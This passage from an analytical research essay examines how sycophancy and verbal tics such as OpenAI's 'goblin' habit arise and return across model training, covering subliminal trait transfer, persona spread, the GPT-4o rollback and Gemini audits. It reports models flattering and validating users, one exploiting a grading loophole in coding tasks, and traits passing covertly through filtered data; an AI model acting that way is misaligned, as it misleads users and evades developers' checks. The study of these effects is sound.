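On the peanut story, for example, the chance that Hermes-3 would switch rose from 12% to 94% when the user gave an opinion. For Meta's chat model, which has the same Llama base, it rose only from 49% to 60%. A model's average level of sycophancy is often present early, but its particular weak spots mostly appear in post-training. The exceptions were five OLMo models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Their base predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the final pattern, as measured by a score that pooled all the kinds of pressure.

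This suggests a further check for the push-down test. If sycophancy returns on the same questions as before, a trace of the old post-training is a likely cause. If it returns on different questions, the new training has probably produced it again. Huang and Cai didn't test this, because they only observed models as their developers had trained them. Developers also changed data, training goals and model size together, so the study can show when sycophancy appeared but can't isolate its cause. Its 240 moral stories and 240 factual claims are all in English, and each has only two possible answers, which makes them much simpler than the requests for advice that people bring to chatbots.

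### Hidden inheritance

The main false positive in a push-down test occurs when a trait returns because supposedly neutral data carry it. A search could find OpenAI's training examples that mentioned goblins because they contained the word, but other traits can pass through data in which nobody can see them.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pick up a trait from another's outputs even when those outputs don't mention it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to say cats. This worked reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models when teacher and student shared a base model, but the trait didn't pass between models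 that started from different random weights. They explain this mathematically. If two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs on any subject also moves its weights towards the other's.

In a push-down test, this could happen if researchers used the old flattering model to write the neutral data. Training on that data could pass on the tendency to flatter even if the researchers removed every compliment.

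It isn't clear how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Its rate before training was 8.9%.

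Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect without LoRA, after training all the weights of a small model called Pythia-160M. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though it was much weaker. For each pairing, they trained many students and compared them with controls that had learned from a teacher without the preference. This table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and by how much:

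| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians exclude students that didn't beat every control, so the typical gain across all students in the lower rows is even smaller. But chance would rarely produce so many successes. There were 774 between Pythia and OLMo, compared with at most 229 in 95% of random reshufflings.

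The two papers may be compatible, because Nief and colleagues mainly studied chat models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, while Tang and colleagues used base models, many with only 160 million. Neither paper shows what would happen in the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. Until someone studies those, it is safer to assume that hidden inheritance is possible and design the test to exclude it.

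### Controls against hidden inheritance

The simplest control is neutral data that no chatbot has influenced, such as conversations between people from before chatbots were common. Filtering a chatbot's answers is less reliable. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, students of three Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

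The old model shouldn't score the new model's answers either. Tang and colleagues also had student models write their own text and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and the students still picked up the teacher's preference. The penalty that keeps many RLHF runs close to an earlier model works similarly. If that earlier model still flatters, the penalty could bring the flattery back, so researchers should use the copy with reduced flattery as the reference.

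If a model has to write the neutral data, researchers can use matched controls to measure how much of the trait the data pass on. They use two versions of the same base model as teachers, one with the trait and one without, and have each write a dataset by answering the same prompts. Suppose flattery in a model trained to flatter less rises from 5% to 20% after training on data from the teacher with the trait, and to 17% after training on data from the other teacher. The teacher's trait then accounts for 3 percentage points of the increase, and the other 12 need another explanation. Nief and colleagues found that results varied much more between datasets from the same teacher than between training runs on one dataset, so researchers should generate several datasets from each teacher. They should also test the model with different system prompts, since a hidden preference may show up with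 only some of them.

Comparing whole datasets can reveal a trait that is not visible in any single answer. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied short answers from models with a hidden bias toward a topic such as Catholicism or New York. Draganov and colleagues had earlier shown that such answers can transfer the bias even to a different family of models, after filters have removed every explicit mention of the topic. Jürß and Liò converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean answers to the same prompts, averaged the differences and looked for the words closest to that average.

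When the clean answers came from an unbiased version of the same teacher, the 20 closest words included some related to the hidden topic for 97% of the datasets. The false alarm rate, measured on topics a dataset didn't have, was 7%. When the teacher was unknown and the clean answers came from other models, the method found the hidden topic in 57% of the datasets, with a false alarm rate of 11%. Flattery may be harder to find this way because it is a way of answering and has no topic.

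Researchers still need to repeat the test in an unrelated lineage, because this greatly weakens any inheritance that depends on shared weights. But the repeat helps little if the second lineage was trained on the same chatbot answers, since ordinary text can carry traits between model families. Researchers can check for overlap in Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish the training data. With two commercial chatbots, outsiders can't rule out overlap, so a trait that returned in both might still have come from a common source.

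## OpenAI's goblin habit: a reward added and withdrawn

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words. They found that use of "goblin" across ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors.

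OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but the company gives no starting rate. If one answer in 100,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 100,000 did afterwards. A weak reward is enough to produce this kind of increase in a rare word. In the two-type model with faithful copying, an advantage of just under 11% per round compounds to a factor of 2.75 after ten rounds.

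With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became common enough for users to notice them too. A second analysis found them concentrated in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt specified an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension with playful language. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic dropped. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, but goblin mentions were still more common than with GPT-5.4. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

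### What retiring Nerdy could change

| | Share of responses | Share of goblin mentions | Mentions per response (ChatGPT average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| Everything else | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 |

The last column is the share of mentions divided by the share of responses. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a non-Nerdy one (26.7 / 0.34).

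If everyone who used Nerdy had switched to ordinary answers, mentions per response would have fallen from 1 to 0.34, or by 66%. This would be a composition effect. (In the Price equation, with personalities as the units, the whole fall would belong in the selection term.)

The actual drop in goblin mentions may have been smaller. People who choose a nerdy personality probably ask about fantasy games more than most, so some of the mentions were due to their questions. If these users' answers without the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins ten times as often as everyone else's, retiring it would have cut mentions by 58%.

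The same arithmetic makes the first rise harder to interpret. Adding a setting like Nerdy to a product without one would raise mentions per response by 193%, more than the 175% OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1. The company doesn't break that figure down by personality, so some of the rise could have come from more people choosing Nerdy. It also acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, so the baseline may already have included some of it.

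### How OpenAI found the reward

Mentions of goblins seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying them. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Keeping the task the same matters because a fairy tale is more likely to mention goblins than a tax calculation is, and the two may also receive different scores for other reasons.

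The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

If the reward had nothing to do with creatures, it should favor them in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favoring creatures in 16. Chance would produce at least 16 out of 21 only 1.3% of the time. But the researchers were looking through several reward signals for a suspicious one, and if they had ten, at least one would look this suspicious by chance about one time in eight. So if there were only a couple of dozen datasets, the audit alone wouldn't be overwhelming evidence. A fluke is unlikely, though, because ChatGPT's traffic, a separate source of data, had already pointed to Nerdy.

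It's less clear whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or the general playfulness of the answers that used it. The reward was meant to favour playfulness, and answers with goblins in them are probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions. Training would have made "goblin" more common in either case. But if general playfulness earned the high scores, any other reward for playful answers would continue to favour goblins after OpenAI withdrew this one.

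### From Nerdy to everything else

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of goblin mentions came from answers written without it. The company therefore tracked how often goblins appeared in answers with and without the prompt during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

The same proportional increase can produce very different absolute increases. For example, the rate could double from 4% to 8% with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. One would expect this if training had raised the model's internal score for the word by a similar amount in both cases. A language model converts these scores to probabilities exponentially, so adding 0.69 to a rare word's score roughly doubles its probability, however rare it was.

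Another reward could have pushed up both rates, so the fact that they rose together doesn't prove that one habit spread from the other. The best check would be a training run without the Nerdy reward, to see whether goblins still became more common in ordinary answers, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried something similar with small models. They gave Qwen3-4B thousands of ordinary requests, along with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin. One answer offers ancient goblin wisdom to a user who asked for the time in Perth. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on these answers under a single system prompt and tested the models under others.

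When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. More distinctive prompts gave a very different result, which also depended on what the model had learned before. These are averages for three such prompts:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the distinctive prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
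|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the distinctive prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then under the distinctive prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned only under a distinctive prompt hardly spread to other prompts. For example, when models were trained under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the rate of mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that line than the average under other prompts. But once a model had some of the habit in its ordinary answers, more training under a distinctive prompt raised mentions under all prompts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the character a model adopts without a system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts.

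If larger models work the same way, OpenAI's models may have occasionally mentioned goblins in ordinary answers before the Nerdy reward took effect. Reusing Nerdy answers as general training examples could also have spread the habit to ordinary answers.

However, Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more easily. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B learned through reinforcement learning to exploit a loophole in the grading of coding problems. It did this in 49.8% of answers under the programmer's prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. But a programmer's prompt is probably closer to the default persona than a nerdy mentor's, so the difference between the two experiments may not be due to the training method.

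Zhao and colleagues also reduced the spread of goblin mentions to other prompts by adding a penalty for changing the answers the model gives without a system prompt. Qwen's rate of mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training prompt stayed around 60%. A company that wanted a nerdy chatbot could try this before dropping the personality.

### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

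GPT-5.5 is not clear evidence of regeneration, even though the goblin habit returned after the Nerdy personality was gone. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have been active for part or all of the run. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, but doesn't say whether the model was trained for it.

Inheritance fits too. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs had a legitimate reason to be there.)

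OpenAI doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5 exceeded GPT-5.4's rate from before or after Nerdy's retirement, so the size of the increase is uncertain. If it exceeded the earlier rate, and Nerdy accounted for about the same share of mentions in GPT-5.4 as across ChatGPT, mentions in ordinary answers must have nearly tripled between the two models. If it exceeded only the later rate, the increase could have been any size. The figures come from production traffic, so some of the rise could also reflect what GPT-5.5's first users were asking about.

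A learning bias could have played a smaller part by producing the first goblins. In the comments on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader points out that fantasy creatures are common in old programmers' slang, and another quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome gathers the characters you type. A model trained on enough of this text might occasionally mention a creature unprompted, and the reward could then have amplified the habit. But this would explain only where the habit came from and wouldn't show regeneration, because GPT-5.5's training data contained goblins and the Nerdy reward may still have been active.

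### Two remedies at once

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. If you want fewer goblins, it makes sense to do both. But a fall in the next model wouldn't reveal which of the two had worked. These invented rates, in mentions per 10,000 answers, show the problem:

| What the developer does | If the reward matters most | If the old examples matter most |
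|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Removes the reward only | 3 | 9 |
| Filters the data only | 9 | 3 |
| Does both | 2 | 2 |

A developer that sees only the first and last rows can't tell the two columns apart. It would need at least one of the middle rows, and could get both by training a small model four times.

The two remedies also affect each other. If OpenAI had filtered the data but kept the reward, the model would have kept mentioning goblins during reinforcement learning, and new examples could have entered the next fine-tuning set. The reward might also have favoured a creature the filter didn't cover. The model could have kept the habit even without the reward, by imitating examples left in the data. Even a thorough word filter might not be enough, since a preference can sometimes pass through training data that never mention it.

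### Telling Codex not to mention goblins

These remedies came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed its habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company added a line to Codex's instructions for the model. The line, which Willison (2026) published on 28 April, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

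Like any such instruction, the line hides the tendency without removing it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line. A researcher could use this command to run the same coding tasks with and without the line, which would measure how strong the tendency is and how much the line suppresses it.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins outside Codex. Gizmodo's *never talk about goblins* describes chat logs posted by a Google employee who ran the model in OpenClaw, a different agent program. At least one of his agents had used the word "goblin" several times in a day.

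A prompt may also fail to suppress a trained habit completely. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them without a system prompt. It still accepted 26.2% with a system prompt telling it to refuse, while the original model accepted none.

The LessWrong post tested five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, for mentions of goblins, with ten answers per prompt from each. When asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two mentions in 50 answers, both from older models. The post, which appeared before OpenAI's explanation, treated these results as evidence against the goblins being a side effect of training and leaned towards the idea that coding personas trigger them.

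Ten answers are too few to rule out a training effect. If GPT-5.5 mentioned a goblin in one chat answer in 100, a set of ten answers would include no goblins about 90% of the time. The idea about coding personas also fits OpenAI's account quite well, since a reward for one nerdy character could easily affect other personas.

In one odd result from the post, GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" in ten out of ten answers without the Codex instructions and "good" every time with them. The instructions are long and the post reports no separate test of the creature line, so that line may not have caused the change.

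### What later models could show

The first model that OpenAI trained entirely after removing the reward and filtering the data would be the most informative one to test. The company has since released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, among others, but no goblin counts have turned up for any of them. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer. In September, OpenAI published a note about better writing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but it contains only selected before-and-after examples, with no general rate for verbal tics. So nothing published about these models supports one explanation over another.

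If the Nerdy reward and the old examples sustained the habit, goblin mentions should fall towards their original level, perhaps over several releases if new models start from old weights. If another reward for playfulness still encourages them, they should persist, especially in playful answers. A learning bias could bring them back even in a model trained from scratch. But a low rate would be ambiguous, because the filter may also have removed whatever in the data led to the first mentions.

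The prevalence figures are OpenAI's own and lack absolute rates or margins of error, so an outside count would also be valuable for GPT-5.5 and its predecessors. The LessWrong post mentions some independent support, which is that the leaderboard Arena found signs of the same habit in its traffic.

Wu and colleagues suggest reporting both the share of answers that contain a verbal tic and the share in which it is unnecessary. The second rate is more useful for goblins, because a model that writes a goblin story on request isn't showing the habit. Researchers could send the same few thousand everyday requests to every model version still available through the API, without a system prompt that might hide the tendency. People could then judge whether each mention of a goblin was necessary.

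## Sycophancy before and after the GPT-4o rollback

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

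In its first, short account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it added that the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

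The two accounts don't quite match. OpenAI describes thumbs ratings in the first as part of how it normally teaches its models, and in the second as an addition. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use of the ratings, since the company had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had already used the ratings more weakly or less directly. In that case, the rollback restored a model trained with less of this reward rather than none.

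OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results looked good in both its standard tests and its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because users liked it. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied partly on user ratings, and the model had been trained to earn good ones.

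### How harmless changes can add up

OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how such changes can still cause trouble together. Suppose the primary reward signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a plain one, while users' ratings score it 0.6 points above. If the developer gives the ratings a fifth of the total weight, flattery still loses, by 0.04 points:

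0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04

Suppose a new memory feature lets the model tailor its compliments to each user, so that the ratings favour flattery by 0.9 points. This makes no difference to training if the ratings aren't part of the reward. If the ratings are also added to the reward, flattery earns a higher total reward.

| Changes in the update | Reward for flattery, relative to a plain answer |
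|---|---|
| Neither | −0.20 |
| Users' ratings only | −0.04 |
| Memory only | −0.20 |
| Both | +0.02 |

A team that tested the changes separately would see no reason to worry about either. After the release, the team could fix the problem by removing either one, so a drop in flattery after both were gone wouldn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

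The April episode is good evidence that a change in training can make a model noticeably more sycophantic within one update. How much more is unknown, because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate of sycophancy for either version. The episode also can't show how sycophancy responds when only the reward changes, because the rollback undid the whole update at once. The system prompt may have been different afterwards too, since OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the next model's training and safety tests, mentions that the company also adjusted the prompt of the version that stayed in service.

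OpenAI never announced that it would stop training on users' ratings. It said the ratings were often useful, and that it would change how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The addition of a reward in April 2025 is therefore well documented, but there is no equally clear date on which OpenAI removed it.

### From a release test to a training penalty

After the rollback, OpenAI promised release tests for sycophancy. It had gone further by the time it released GPT-5 on 7 August. During training, it graded the new models' answers for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real ones, and used the grade as a reward signal. This makes s negative in the two-type model. GPT-5 can therefore show what happens when a developer penalises sycophancy, rather than when a developer merely stops rewarding it.

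OpenAI then compared the models on a fixed set of messages that could draw out a sycophantic answer. Its gpt-5-main model, the successor to GPT-4o, answers most questions in ChatGPT, and gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) | Difference from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% |

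In early A/B tests, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the training reward also scored these tests. If it did, the models could have learned to avoid what that grader penalizes, and the scores would exaggerate the improvement. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found a large drop in independent tests, so the improvement is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

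The GPT-4o in this comparison was the latest version, from well after the rollback, yet it still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as gpt-5-main. The rollback had removed the sudden increase but left plenty of sycophancy that further training could reduce.

### Pressure in the other direction

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models with paid raters, reported an immediate backlash. Some users found GPT-4o more personable and engaging, called GPT-5 stiff and robotic, and wanted the old model back.

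This gave OpenAI a reason to move the other way, but it's hard to say how strong a reason. Complaints come from the people who care most, and they may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, not its readiness to agree. A model can be warm while telling you that your business plan won't work. If a company responds by bringing back an older, more flattering model, the average level of flattery rises because the mix of models in use has changed, and nobody learns how newly trained models respond to the demand.

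OpenAI released its next newly trained model, GPT-5.1, in November 2025. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the Instant version as more conversational than OpenAI's earlier chat model. It doesn't mention the complaints about GPT-5, though they would be an obvious motive for the change. Some users then had the opposite complaint, that the model was overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to find the goblins.

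The addendum doesn't include GPT-5.1's score on the sycophancy test that OpenAI had used for GPT-5. The nearest substitute is a test of emotional reliance, which checks for answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 Instant, from November, did slightly worse on it than the 3 October version of GPT-5 Instant, but better than the 15 August version. Between August and October, OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Whether the more conversational GPT-5.1 appears to encourage more or less attachment therefore depends on which earlier version it is compared with.

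Early measurements with real users also suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model, though with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the prepared conversations but better in real use, and OpenAI had high confidence in the real-use result. The prepared conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long and already contain bad answers from earlier models, so a model could do worse on them but better in ordinary chats.

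### What the later system cards allow

OpenAI has released many models since, but no score from GPT-5's sycophancy test has turned up for any of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy. It does give results for four Instant models on a newer test of emotional reliance, in which a simulated user keeps the conversation going and reacts to what the model writes. These are the shares of the models' messages that broke OpenAI's policy:

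| Model | Messages that encouraged emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 3.7% |

OpenAI reports that the increase in GPT-5.5 was not statistically significant, and it saw no increase when it tried the model with real users, so the results do not show that a trait OpenAI had reduced came back. Even a real increase would be weak evidence about sycophancy, because a model can encourage attachment without agreeing with a false claim.

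The series can't simply be extended to the newest models either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the latest scores with those in earlier cards. Astra did better on emotional reliance than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested alongside it. That comparison is sound, but its scores can't be added to the table above.

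The only figure found for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is second-hand. According to a fact-checking note, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 on an evaluation set called Petri. If that's right, a second company achieved a large reduction within a short series of models. OpenAI's reduction was 64%, but on a different test with a different starting point, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic did better.

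### Three generations of Gemini

Companies choose which tests to publish, so independent test series are especially valuable. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight of Google's Gemini models from three generations on the same 350 prompts. Keough collected all 8,830 answers within about two months, between October 2025 and January 2026, so the comparison doesn't depend on old scores from a different grader.

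The prompts covered seven kinds of pressure, including false premises, claims of authority, requests for approval of a lifestyle, and demands for praise of the user's intellect. Every model answered each prompt three times, first with no added instructions, then with a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and then with a longer instruction to work through a list of checks before answering. Another model scored each answer from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

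| Generation | All models, all conditions | All models, no added instructions | Flash model only, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 1.53 |

The first column understates how sycophantic the models are by default, because two thirds of the design included instructions that discouraged sycophancy. Without those instructions, the increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is 0.74 points instead of 0.40.

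The generations also contain different kinds of model, which explains part of the change in the first two columns. Keough tested no Pro model from generation 2.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sycophantic model in the study. The third column avoids this problem by following only Flash, a smaller model that appears in every generation. Flash's score rose by 0.28 and then fell by 0.18, reversing about two thirds of the increase, whereas the averages for whole generations suggest a nearly complete reversal.

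The recovery was also uneven across kinds of sycophancy. When users demanded praise and the model had no added instructions, Flash scored 2.77, then 3.66, then 2.64, so it flattered slightly less in generation 3.0 than in 2.0. But across all models and conditions, the share of answers that refused or corrected users who claimed authority fell from 97.6% to 96.2% to 92.7%.

One reason for caution about these scores is that the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested and gave itself the lowest average. To check for bias, Keough had DeepSeek V3 rescore some of the answers. The Gemini judge was stricter by about half a point in all three generations (0.56, 0.50 and 0.51), so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own generation. The check against human raters is much weaker, because four of the five raters were Keough and three relatives, and the raters' sycophancy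 scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the judge's.

The audit doesn't show why sycophancy rose and fell. Google may have changed its rewards, data or base models between generations, and Keough doesn't claim to know the mechanism. Without a dated change in incentives, the audit isn't a natural experiment, but it is evidence against the idea that sycophancy stays at the same level whatever developers do.

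### No clear trend across the market

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested many more models with a narrower measure. They took 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and wrote two opening messages for each, one from a user leaning each way. They sent all 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted how many considerations in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

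Every model offered more support than opposition. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 sycophancy has risen only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, the models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as a version that the researchers had prompted to make users feel confident.

Every model leaned towards the user, but the set-up may have contributed to this. All the models received a system prompt that described a friendly conversation and asked for replies of about two sentences. In a friendly reply that short, a speaker may well mention the points in the user's favour first. The researchers counted the 24.4% of replies that contained no considerations on either side as evenly balanced, which pulls the averages towards neutral.

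The lack of a trend is also compatible with large changes inside one company. If OpenAI's models became less one-sided while another company's became more so, the overall trend across all 54 could stay flat. The measure would also miss some of what OpenAI was trying to fix, because a model can stop calling a user's idea brilliant and still list three reasons for it and one against. But Conlon and Schwardmann also rated flattery and agreement separately, and found no significant trend in either.

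### Do people reward agreement?

Training on user approval can make a model sycophantic if people approve of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 also suggests that people approve of sycophancy. Users liked the updated model in A/B tests, and the company concluded that their ratings can favour agreeable answers. But those users were judging the whole update, so they may have liked it for its better memory or fresher knowledge.

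Conlon and Schwardmann tested the demand for sycophancy more directly. In the main part of their study, 1,500 participants each made ten of the 30 decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, and then chatted with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or did not chat at all. In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic version.

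Participants slightly preferred the ordinary version. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. After using the more sycophantic version, they were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision. This difference is only marginally significant, and it is small given that about 65% of participants overall wanted the same chatbot again.

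The experiment didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than today's, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer one. Satisfaction might peak near the current level of sycophancy, which would give developers a reason to stay there. It might also keep rising as sycophancy falls, and then developers would gain from reducing it. The results fit both possibilities, though Conlon and Schwardmann lean towards the view that companies have already matched their models to what users like.

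People may also respond differently to agreement and to flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in AI. Training on approval could therefore produce a model that flatters users less but agrees with them just as often.

Users also have less reason to leave a sycophantic chatbot than one might think. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The ordinary chatbot apparently gave people enough new information to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on how far apart people's decisions were. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected a sycophantic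 chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

The same experiment used GPT-4o in half of its design and the much newer GPT-5.2 in the other half, and participants didn't know which they were talking to. They rated GPT-5.2 as more useful and more enjoyable, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. But people deciding how to split money with a stranger want different things from people who talk to a chatbot every evening, so the demand for GPT-4o in the August 2025 backlash could have come from people whose preferences this experiment didn't measure.

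The evidence so far suggests that ratings of single answers can reward agreement, but that people who have finished a conversation don't want more agreement than they already get. A thumbs-up is a quick reaction to an answer that has just pleased someone. Willingness to use the chatbot again is a closer measure of the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI said it wanted to emphasise.

The research lacks an experiment that trains a model on real users' ratings and then continues training without them. El and Zou's experiment with a simulated audience approximated only the first step. Until someone does both, the evidence on approval can show that a reward for sycophancy exists, but not how much of today's sycophancy depends on it.

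### Three readings

One interpretation is that developers still reward agreement, though no longer in its crudest form. This easily explains the April update, and also why sycophancy survived the rollback, since OpenAI kept using user feedback. It also fits the Gemini audit if Google changed the balance of its rewards between generations.

This reading doesn't easily explain why models defer to users before anyone has trained them on approval, which Huang and Cai found in most of the lineages they studied across 741 checkpoints. It also fits almost any result. Outsiders don't know the full list of rewards, so whenever sycophancy persists, they can suppose that some reward still favours it. To make the claim testable, a developer would have to publish how much weight it gave to users' ratings in successive models.

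Alternatively, learning biases may regenerate sycophancy whatever developers reward. People often agree with one another in ordinary text, and a model trained on that text might learn to do the same. This would explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found some sycophancy in all 54 models. But the models' developers also hire raters with similar tastes and often train on the outputs of one another's models, so a shared reward or copying could explain the finding too.

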